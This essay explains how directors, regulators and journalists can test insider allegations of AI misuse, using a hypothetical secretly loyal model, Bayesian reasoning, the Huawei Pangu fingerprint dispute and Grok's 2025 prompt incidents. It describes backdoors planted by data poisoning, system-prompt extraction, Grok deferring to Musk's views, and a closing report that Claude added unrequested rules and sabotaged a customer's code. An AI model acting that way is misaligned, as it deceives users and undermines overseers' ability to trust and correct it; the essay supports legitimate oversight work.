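# Verifying an insider's allegation about frontier AI misuse without access to the model

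## What insiders allege and how outsiders can test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build such models do much of the work out of public view, including choosing the training data, writing instructions that users never see, and using versions that nobody outside can try. Employees see some of this work, and occasionally one accuses the company of misusing a model. A director, official or reporter who cannot examine that model then has to decide whether the accusation is credible. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat whistleblowers as a backstop to public disclosure and independent audits, because a company finds it harder to deceive its auditors when staff feel free to report the deception. Whistleblowing can only serve this purpose if someone can tell true reports from false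 ones.

### One allegation, four claims

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells a director of an AI company that the chief executive ordered a training run that made the company's main model favour him, and kept the run out of the logs. The model now praises his businesses and plays down criticism of him.

Researchers take the possibility of secretly loyal models seriously. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines them as models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and it names an AI company executive as one possible beneficiary. But the possibility of such a model is poor evidence that this company built one.

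The engineer has made four claims: that the run took place, that someone concealed it from people entitled to know, that its purpose was to favour the chief executive, and that he ordered it. Some of these could be true and others false. The run may have been a routine experiment that somebody forgot to label. It may have been kept secret for an ordinary commercial reason. Or an eager subordinate may have done it without being asked.

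Splitting the allegation also guards against the common error of thinking a whole story is likely because each part is. Suppose the director thinks it 90% likely that the run took place, 80% likely that someone concealed it if it did, 60% likely that it had the alleged purpose if both are true, and 60% likely that the chief executive ordered it if all three are true. Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 26%.

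### Training, weights, prompts and logs

A model learns through training, in which software feeds it a very large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Later, usually much smaller rounds of training shape its manner and aims. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

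A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Nobody can identify a model's aims just by reading its weights.

A system prompt is text that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's message, usually without the user seeing it. The operator can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

Logs are records that computers write as they work, such as which job ran on which chips, who started it, and who changed a file and when. A transcript records one model run, including its inputs, outputs, actions and, if the company keeps it, the model's reasoning text.

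### Three kinds of allegation

In a secret training run, a company trains a large model and conceals this from those entitled to know, such as its board or a regulator. The size of the run tends to make it detectable, because someone has to buy or rent the chips, power and cool them, and do without them for other work, which leaves physical and commercial traces. Inside the company, an auditor can compare the computing use that managers declared with the use recorded in the machines' logs.

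The training run the engineer describes might leave no visible trace, because biasing an existing model takes far less computing than building one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that a trigger switches on) in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those models are small by frontier standards, and a backdoor is not quite what the engineer describes, but the result suggests that an executive might not need a separate run. Secretly adding a few files to an authorised run could be enough, in which case the evidence to look for would be an unusual batch of data.

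Other insiders allege that a company has given a model a hidden instruction or a hidden objective, which leave different evidence. A hidden instruction is an undisclosed direction in the system prompt or the surrounding software. Because it is text or code, the company's version history will often show who added it and when, and the behaviour stops when someone deletes it. A hidden objective is an undisclosed aim that training has put into the weights, so it remains when the operator removes the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne explain that it is harder to trace because security tools can flag a change in code, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious sign in the finished system. An investigator has to examine the data files, records of their origin, the training code, and versions of the model saved before and after training.

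In the remaining kind of allegation, an employee may allege that a company uses an internal-only model, meaning one it has not released, for purposes it conceals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent. Concealed use need not involve new chips or a new building, so outsiders may see nothing. The traces are access logs, transcripts, and whatever the model produced. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that would help: roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, what tasks they give the model, how long it works without human steering, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internal ones. The paper deliberately includes models that the public can also use, if staff rely on them for sensitive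 work such as AI research. Otherwise, a company could truthfully deny having a secret model while hiding what it does with a public one.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access only lets the auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access covers related materials, including training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

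The advantage of black-box testing is that it examines the system itself rather than a description of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that this access is of limited use. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they will probably miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase. A crude, constant bias is easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne think standard tests would catch systematic political bias fairly easily, and such tests should also catch a model that flatters its owner in every conversation.

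Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. So when a company announces that an auditor had white-box access, outsiders can ask whether the auditor saw the training data.

Lack of access to the model, though, is less of an obstacle to testing the engineer's allegation than it may seem. An auditor with full access to the weights might establish that the model favours the chief executive, but not that he ordered this or that the board did not know. A model may also learn to favour a famous man from ordinary training text. The evidence of whether he ordered it and whether the board knew is in approval emails, request tickets, minutes and the memories of staff, all of which Brundage and colleagues include among the things an auditor may need to see.

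### What a board, a regulator and a journalist can ask for

The board formally has the widest reach. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, a director may inspect books and records for purposes reasonably related to the role. A board can also question executives, hire outside investigators, and keep what it learns private unless a court or regulator demands it. But it relies on management to fetch the records, and in the invented case that means relying on the accused man. Transformer's article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, describes a similar conflict at OpenAI, whose internal reporting channels ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

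A regulator can compel answers, but only on subjects within its remit. In the United States, some agencies can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, answers or testimony before any lawsuit. In Europe, the Commission can send an AI provider a request for information under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to report some information without a demand. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), they must submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

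The engineer's story fits these rules badly. California's list of catastrophic risks covers weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that AI systems commit autonomously, and systems that evade control. A model that flatters its owner falls under none of these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer because it includes harmful manipulation. So a regulator might have all the powers it needs but no clear grounds to use them.

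Charnock and colleagues want developers to give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence, and to give the public a summary. Under this arrangement, an official may learn whether an allegation is true but be unable to say so publicly.

A journalist cannot compel anyone to give her information. She can query the public version of the model, read permits and court filings, ask the company for comment, and receive what people choose to give her. She can promise to keep a source's name secret, though legal protection for that promise varies from place to place. Her source also runs a greater risk, because the protections in SB 53 that Kodama and Chen describe cover reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors and certain colleagues, but not to the press.

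Perhaps for this reason, whistleblowers tend to go to the press last. The reporter in Transformer says that most have already raised the matter informally and then failed with an official channel. Those earlier complaints leave dated records that an investigator can use. SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on risk, and to send a monthly update to anyone who used it. If the engineer has such messages from before she fell out with her manager, it is harder to argue that she invented the story afterwards.

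### Weighing what turns up

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting opinion with new evidence. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds one should assign to the claim after seeing the evidence.

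Suppose the director starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the run took place. She then obtains a usage record showing that a block of chips was busy for nine days under no project name. She judges such a record 40% likely if the run happened and 5% likely if it did not, since people sometimes forget to label jobs. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 20, a probability of about 29%. A technician at the firm that hosts the chips, who has never met the engineer, then recalls being told to leave those machines off a weekly report. If that is five times as likely when the engineer's story is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

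A second director who began at 1 to 200 would reach only 1 to 5, or 17%, on the same evidence. The directors can't use Bayes' rule to decide whose prior is right, and nobody has a reliable count of secret training runs to base one on. They can use it to see that they disagree about the prior and not about the evidence. It also helps them separate the claim that a run happened from the claim about what it was for, since chip activity is evidence of the first but reveals almost nothing about the second. How high the odds must be before anyone acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

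The multiplication is only valid if each new ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. If the technician had heard the story from the engineer, his account would have been about as likely whether or not the run took place, and the probability should have stayed at 29%. Similarly, two newspapers that each quote "a person familiar with the matter" may have spoken to the same person. Corroboration means evidence that does not depend on the person who made the claim, so it matters how each witness knows what he reports. Witnesses can also be only partly independent. If two engineers separately report what they read on the same dashboard, their agreement makes it less likely that either is lying, but does not make it less likely that the dashboard was faulty.

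Accurate detail misleads people in a similar way. The engineer correctly gives the project's code name, the layout of the executive floor and the week the chips were busy. This is strong evidence that she had access, and it rules out an impostor, which matters if the account came in anonymously. But a real engineer with a false or mistaken story would know the same things, so once her access is established, these details have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the central claim. The details worth investigating are those that would exist only if the claim were true, such as the name of a data file that later turns up in a backup she could not have edited.

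An investigator needs to establish a document's provenance, meaning where it came from and who or what made it, before assessing its content. The chain of custody is the account of everyone who has held the document since. A screenshot from a phone has weak provenance, while a log that the hosting firm hands directly to an investigator has much better provenance, though someone with write access, possibly a capable model, may have altered the log earlier. An investigator can compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, on the day a file arrives. This makes later alterations detectable, but not earlier ones. For this reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep tamper-proof logs, and auditable records of what training data they used and where it came from, before anyone makes an accusation.

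The same arithmetic applies to missing evidence. If a frontier-scale run would leave a trace in power use 95% of the time, and a competent search finds none, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05, and the odds that the claim is true fall to about a twentieth of what they were. If a small run would leave such a trace only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 0.9 and the odds barely change. The engineer alleges an unlogged run, so an empty log is expected whether or not the run happened, and it should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who believes the allegation can explain away any missing trace this way, so the director should write down before she looks which traces the chief executive could not have erased, such as the hosting firm's bill or complaints from colleagues whose own jobs had to wait.

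A clean audit deserves the same scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the assurance they give. Their lowest level takes a few weeks and relies largely on the company's own statements. The next takes months and includes interviews with staff. They say neither can detect an undisclosed training run. A multiyear audit with white-box access and sound accounting of all computing could detect a major one, but the engineer's run may not have been major. In January 2026 they also judged that level of audit very difficult at best. If the chief executive responds with a favourable report from a three-week audit, the director's odds that the allegation is true should hardly change.

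## The Huawei Pangu allegation: an anonymous insider and public model weights

In July 2025 outsiders could test an insider's accusation using the model's weights, which the director in the invented case did not have. Huawei had published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model of 72 billion weights, on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group argued that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model that its rival Alibaba had released the year before, and accused Huawei of breaching copyright and fabricating parts of its technical report. The next day Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied copying and said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's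 AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). By 6 July a long account in Chinese was circulating. Its author claimed to work on the Pangu team and alleged that colleagues had copied Qwen's weights and then tried to disguise them.

### How the fingerprint works

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, a model that splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, presents a way of grouping these blocks so that the work spreads more evenly. Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights every time. A developer can convert a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its weights into the new structure and training further, a process called upcycling. Huawei could therefore have designed a new architecture and still started from another developer's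 weights.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the paper that HonestAGI posted, looked for a pattern that survives this kind of conversion. A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and this part holds four large tables of weights known as the query, key, value and output matrices. The method has five steps:

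1. Take the query matrix of each layer and compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in it, which measures how widely they spread. This gives a list σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L, with one entry per layer.
2. Normalise the list by subtracting its mean from every entry and dividing by the list's own standard deviation. Only the shape of the curve is left, meaning where the spread rises and falls between the first layer and the last.
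3. If the other model has a different number of layers, stretch the shorter list to match by drawing straight lines between its points.
4. Compute the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the curves have exactly the same shape and near 0 if they have nothing in common.
5. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices, and average the results.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

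Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models known to be derived from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same curves as Meta's original. Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by upcycling a dense model, still closely resembled that model.

### How surprising is 0.927?

Those checks suggest that copied models tend to match. Inferring copying from a match also requires knowing how often models with no common ancestor match, and the paper offers little evidence on this. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even if all 66 pairs were unrelated and none reached 0.9, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of false matches at three divided by 66, or about 4.5%, so the test could only be relied on for a likelihood ratio of about 20. In fact, many of the pairs were related, and each model appears in eleven pairs, so the real support is weaker. A likelihood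 ratio of about 20 can turn an improbable claim into a serious suspicion, but it does not justify the near-certainty with which Yoon and colleagues write.

The statistic also reduces billions of weights to four lists of a few dozen numbers, and if neighbouring layers have similar values, each list contains less independent information than its length suggests. Two models whose values both rise with depth will correlate well for that reason alone. Two models in the Qwen family can reach a correlation of 0.9, so a rival that closely followed Qwen's published recipe might get near it too, although some of the Qwen models may themselves be copies of one another.

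HonestAGI conceded part of this on its project page, which survives in a copy by sweetsky123, *LLM-Fingerprint*. It said that one or two kinds of overlap can be coincidence, and that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices. Pangu and Qwen scored highest on those matrices, so the 0.973 may be the least informative of the four numbers.

The group answered that it had found resemblances almost everywhere it looked. The most interesting were in the bias terms, extra constants that some models add to the query, key and value calculations. Qwen models up to version 2.5 had them, while most other open models had dropped them. Borrowing Qwen's design would explain why Pangu has bias terms, but not why their values rise and fall with Qwen's. Still, these resemblances are not independent evidence, because whatever made the attention weights similar, whether copying or a shared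 recipe, would probably have made the rest similar too.

The method did better in later research. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a competing test, and its 2026 revision reports an accuracy of 0.996 for HonestAGI's method on a benchmark of related and unrelated models. But the benchmark doesn't include upscaled models, which are the closest match to what HonestAGI alleged.

Other fingerprints have produced false matches. Zhang found that the REEF fingerprint gave similarity scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known common ancestor. *FNF* (2026) reports the same fault in CKA, the similarity measure REEF uses. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could choose inputs that make unrelated models look related. This method would not work on HonestAGI's main test, which uses no inputs, but an accuser can still try many statistics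 and publish the one that matches. Chance matches also become more likely as people compare more models, a problem that *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves for further study.

Zhang's own test is harder to explain away because it looks for traces of the random numbers a developer uses to start training a model from scratch. Two teams using the same published research and websites would still start with different numbers. Zhang takes the two models' embedding tables, the weights that represent each word or word fragment, and finds the rotation that best lines them up. If one model is a copy, this rotation is usually close to a reordering of columns. If the models are unrelated, it looks random, and Zhang can calculate how improbable a given fit would be by chance. To check the test, Zhang trained four small models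 from two random starts and two datasets, and only those with the same start matched. Zhang's revision still lists Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin", separate from the known derivatives and the independently developed models.

### The copyright notice and the changed vocabulary

Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Programmers often start from someone else's open-source file and keep its notice in place, and according to Yicai Global, Huawei acknowledged in its statement that it had used other open-source code under the relevant standards. The notice is good evidence that someone at Huawei worked from Qwen's code, but weak evidence about the model's weights, because it would be unsurprising whether or not the weights were copied.

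Pangu's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads, differs from Qwen's. Zhang's experiments suggest that this difference is only weak evidence in Huawei's favour. Zhang gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and a blank embedding table, then trained it further. After about 3.3 billion fragments of text, the test again linked it to the original, matching 828 of 896 internal channels.

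HonestAGI also suggested that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to hide the copying. An innocent explanation comes from the self-described employee, who recalls that the team replaced the tokenizer of an earlier Pangu model because the old one used a whole fragment for every digit, space and Chinese character, which wasted computing. So the lab had an ordinary reason to change tokenizers, and it also had experience of doing so on a finished model.

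### What rested on the insider's word

Weights can show at most that one model descends from another. Any evidence of who ordered the copying, which managers knew and whether anyone tried to hide it had to come from the anonymous account, *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu".

To prove they were on the team, the author lists laboratory directors, the military-style names of internal units, long stays in Suzhou hotels before deadlines, and a Saturday tea that once included crayfish. These details, like the engineer's knowledge of the executive floor, are evidence that the author had access, but they are not evidence of copying.

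The author is fairly frank about sources, saying at the outset that some claims are colleagues' stories. These include the most damaging claim, that a team used several methods to remove Qwen's "watermark", including deliberate training on dirty data. The claim that managers stopped staff from reporting an earlier case of copying is also second-hand. The author is unsure how many senior leaders knew. On the other hand, the author says that the disguise took enough computing to train a model of the same size from scratch, which raises the question of why a team would copy one instead. The account suggests that the motive was quick results, since within days the new model had caught up with an older Pangu model in internal tests.

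Some statements are specific enough to check. According to the author, an earlier Pangu model with 135 billion weights was an enlarged Qwen 1.5 110B. It had 82 layers, while the Huawei model it had supposedly grown from had 107, and its code still used Qwen's name. Outside customers received it, so there may be copies that Huawei does not control. For a later model of 718 billion weights, the author says, the team loaded its starting point from a directory named after DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese company's model. An investigator with access to the job records could look for that path. The author also claims that the team behind Pangu Pro MoE told colleagues it had grown out of Huawei's own 7-billion-weight model. That would contradict Huawei's claim, reported by The Decoder, to have trained it from scratch. Comparing the two models' weights could test whether one grew out of the other.

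The author published no internal documents, for fear that Huawei's security staff would trace them, and conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough. The author had read that analysis, so repeating its conclusion about Qwen 2.5 14B did not independently confirm it. HonestAGI said that several people claiming to be on the team had written to support the accusation, but that it could not establish who they were. Outsiders could not rule out that the author was one of them. They also repeated the story about DeepSeek-V3, which outsiders could not test because Huawei had not yet released the model concerned.

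Nobody appears to have publicly verified the author's identity. *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI insiders, refers to a "self-described employee". The author may have unintentionally provided a way to check by mentioning a request to be removed from the author lists of some Pangu technical reports. A name missing from a later version would be a public trace, but following it could expose the source.

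HonestAGI was hardly better known. Zhang Xinyue reported that the paper's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The author's anonymity mattered much less, because anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation.

Later events have increased suspicion but added little evidence. HonestAGI's original page disappeared from GitHub, which the group called inexplicable. The laboratory director accused in the account has since left Huawei, and DIGITIMES reported that his exit revived the controversy. Both events could have causes unrelated to the allegation.

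### Meta's Llama 4

Three months earlier, in April 2025, an anonymous post had alleged that Meta trained its Llama 4 models on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use to measure a model's ability, which would inflate their scores. Meta denied it. Meta had published the weights, as Huawei later did, but they were much less useful for checking the allegation because there was no second model to compare them with, and a good score alone doesn't show whether a model has seen the questions before.

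A narrower criticism proved true. Meta had entered a special version of its model on a popular leaderboard, different from the version it released. This was far easier to establish because people outside Meta could use both. It suggests that Meta was willing to show its model in a flattering light, which perhaps makes the larger allegation a little more likely. But it does not show that anyone trained on test questions, and a reader already inclined to believe the post could easily mistake it for confirmation.

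### When the weights are secret

Most developers of the strongest models do not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat HonestAGI's calculation on them. Outsiders can test only the models' answers. Such tests can expose a copy when the original has rare, recognisable knowledge. Zhang recounts that people identified the model Llama3-V as a copy of MiniCPM because it could read rare oracle-bone inscriptions. But the original developer usually has to reveal what to look for.

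A court or regulator that can compel access could easily compare the models' weights. Zhang's comparison takes less than an hour on one personal computer. HonestAGI's method needs only a few hundred numbers from each model, which a company could hand over without disclosing the weights. But the company would choose the file, so someone independent would have to confirm that it holds the model customers use, for instance by running it and comparing its answers with those of the public service.

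Even with the right file, comparing weights only helps establish whether two models share an origin. It would help little in the engineer's case, because nobody disputes that the model that flatters the chief executive was derived from the company's main model.

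## Grok in 2025: finding hidden instructions from public answers

People who cannot compare two models' weights can still question a chatbot and look for a pattern in its answers. In 2025 they did this repeatedly with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok was unusually easy to study because it runs partly as an account on the social network X, where anyone can tag it under a post and its reply is public and dated.

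### February and May: two changes that xAI admitted

In February, Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and The Decoder (2025) both mentioned this incident in May, when xAI gave the same explanation again. An instruction to leave things out is hard to spot from answers alone, because answers on unrelated topics look normal and answers about Musk just cite fewer critical sources than they otherwise might.

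The May instruction was much more conspicuous. On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, reported dozens of such replies, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* says they continued for several hours. Because the topic kept appearing whatever the question, the natural guess was that someone had added an instruction. When users asked, Grok replied that its system prompt told it to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even in unrelated answers.

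xAI soon confirmed that there had been an instruction. According to the company's post, which Neowin (2025) reproduced, somebody modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the words that IT-Online quoted, and broke xAI's internal policies. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock, but it did not name the person responsible.

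Grok's answers could not have revealed the person's name either, or whether the person really lacked permission. Those facts would be in access records and staff messages. Users cannot demand these, but prosecutors, such as those investigating X in Paris, may be able to.

### How many odd replies are too many?

Screenshots are weaker evidence than they look, because people post strange answers and ignore ordinary ones. If a chatbot writes half a million replies a day and goes off topic to discuss South Africa in one of every 10,000, its users could collect 50 examples a day even if its instructions hadn't changed. Grok's replies in May 2025 were persuasive because so many on one subject came within a few hours. A tester can get much better evidence by choosing her questions in advance and counting every answer.

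Say she asks 200 questions about football, recipes and the like, each in a new conversation, and six of the answers bring up South Africa. If each answer strays with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that exactly k of n answers stray is:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the normal rate is one in 1,000, she should expect 0.2 stray answers in 200. Adding up P(k) for six and above gives a probability of about 0.00000007, or one in 14 million.

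She will rarely know the normal rate that well. Suppose instead that she saved the answers to 1,000 similar questions a month earlier, and none mentioned South Africa. The rule of thumb used above for Huawei's fingerprint puts the upper limit on the normal rate at three in 1,000. Even at that rate, six or more stray answers would turn up in only about one in 27,000 such tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

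The formula works only if the answers are independent. If she asks all 200 questions in one conversation, the first stray answer becomes part of the model's input and makes a second more likely. Replies in a single thread on X have the same problem.

The probability is how likely her count would be if the model were behaving normally. A tiny probability doesn't mean that somebody planted an instruction, because retraining or a search tool that keeps returning the same few posts could also have changed the model's behaviour.

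### July: a model that looked up its owner's opinions

In July, days before xAI launched its Grok 4 model, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". By then xAI was publishing its prompts, and people suspected a line saying that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his write-up *Grok* (2025) that xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt, apparently because of the posts, but that he then found the same line in Grok 4's prompt. The removal is fair evidence that xAI suspected the line, but much weaker evidence that the line was enough to produce the posts.

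Willison was mainly investigating users' observation that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. He bought a subscription and asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The app displays a summary of the model's reasoning and searches, so he could see that Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". According to MacRumors, the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one such answer concerned Musk's views.

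This looks like a real case of what the engineer alleged, a company's model deferring to its owner. A hidden instruction was an obvious possible explanation after the February and May incidents, but Willison doubted it for two reasons.

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the full instructions for its search tool. Grok supplied both, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. It also included an instruction not to mention the guidelines unless a user explicitly asked, which suggested to Willison that xAI was not trying to hide them.

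His other reason was that Grok responded differently when he changed the wording. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side. An instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should have affected both answers. Willison guessed that Grok "knows" it is xAI's model and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asks for its own opinion, it looks for Musk's.

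The wording test is clever but relies on few runs. Willison knew of four runs of the original question. In three, Grok searched for Musk's views, and in the fourth it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". If Grok searches for Musk's views three times in four, a single run of the new wording would show no such search a quarter of the time by chance alone. Twenty runs of each wording would have been far more convincing.

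On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. In a statement he quoted, the company said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The statement is not fully independent confirmation of Willison's guess, since he had published it four days earlier and an innocent explanation suited xAI. Still, he had based it on evidence that anyone with a subscription could check.

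The same statement explained why Grok 4 had also called itself "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier posts by an older model. Grok 4 then repeated the name without anyone instructing it to.

xAI dealt with both problems by adding instructions. One line told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. So a behaviour that stops after an edit to the prompt need not have started with one.

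### Can a model be trusted to repeat its prompt?

Asking a model for its system prompt often works, because the model can copy it out. But a model can also make up a plausible prompt. It may be especially likely to do this when the question reveals what the asker suspects, as in "were you told to talk about South Africa?"

A tester can guard against invented prompts by asking for the whole text, in neutral words and in several new conversations. An invented prompt will usually vary between attempts, whereas a long text that comes back word for word probably has a real source. But that source may be a published prompt that the model learned in training or found by searching, rather than its current instructions, so the tester should turn search off and look for passages that were never published.

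A line missing from an extracted prompt is harder to interpret than a line that appears. The model may have skipped it, or the prompt may include an instruction not to repeat it. Willison's extract made it less likely that Grok had an instruction about Musk, but it could not have revealed one that xAI's software added only to certain questions.

### Comparing the app, the developer interface and the calendar

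Most AI companies also sell access through a developer interface, or API, where programmers write their own system prompts. If the public app brings up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions and the same model behaves normally through the API, the cause is probably in the app's prompt or software, not in the weights. A programmer can also run a published prompt with and without a suspect line. That would have directly tested the line about political incorrectness.

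The comparison fails if the two services differ in other ways, such as in their search tools or exact model version. A company can also add text or other controls to API requests.

Answers from different dates are easiest to compare when old ones survive, as they do on X. Users could have checked xAI's account of the May incident, because a run of off-topic replies from before 3:15 a.m. would have contradicted it. But other things can change on the same day as a prompt. The Decoder reported that Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. Sometimes the cause is a routine technical change. In an August 2025 notice that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic told users that its Claude models might have seemed less intelligent because of a change to its inference stack, the software that runs a finished model.

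Statistical tests can pick up changes too slight for a reader to notice. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples: one set of answers from a model the tester trusts, and one from the service she doubts, both to the same questions. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that the two services would give any particular answer equally often. A common way to test this has four steps:

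1. Compute a number for how different the two sets of answers are.
2. Mix the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets, and compute the number again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the random sets differ at least as much as the real ones did. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the deals, reject the null hypothesis.

*Model Equality Testing* came with a dataset of a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. Compression and watermarking are ordinary engineering choices, but they can also change the distribution of answers. A positive result therefore means that the service differs from the reference, and the tester still has to find out why.

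*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three resellers who claim to offer well-known models, comparing their answers with those from the official services on four sets of questions and eight model configurations. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both failed on questions in mathematics and science, and a separate fingerprinting method also suggested that they differed from the official models. The agreement is useful because a single test at the 5% level will sometimes fail an honest seller. If all eight configurations had faced all four sets of questions, the 32 tests would have produced between one and two false alarms on average.

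The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the questions asked. Almost any set of questions would have revealed Grok's May instruction, but the test would probably have missed the February one unless some questions concerned Musk, Trump or misinformation.

When the official service is itself under suspicion, as in the engineer's case, the only reference to compare it with may be the same service at an earlier date. A journalist who hears an allegation should therefore start saving answers that day, in case the company quietly removes the instruction.

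### What the published prompts prove

After May, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated record of every edit to a file. The record proves what xAI put in the file and when, but not that Grok's servers load that file, that they load nothing else, or that xAI publishes each edit when it takes effect. According to xAI, someone had already bypassed its review process to change the live prompt, and a person who can do that could change it without updating the public copy.

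Publishing the prompt still makes lying about it riskier. Users can ask Grok for its prompt and compare the answer with the published file, and they can check whether Grok's behaviour changes when the file does. If Grok repeatedly recited a line that was missing from GitHub, xAI would have to explain it. But to confirm that the published prompt matches the one in use, an independent auditor would need to capture all the text that reaches the model in a random sample of real conversations, including anything the software adds, and compare its hash with the published version's.

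### Keeper and Anthropic

Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a matchmaking app whose engineers use Claude to write code. On 27 November 2026 he said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged Keeper's software for estimating IQ. This time the model's developer, Anthropic, denied the accusation. Kozloski had all of Keeper's code, but no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's records.

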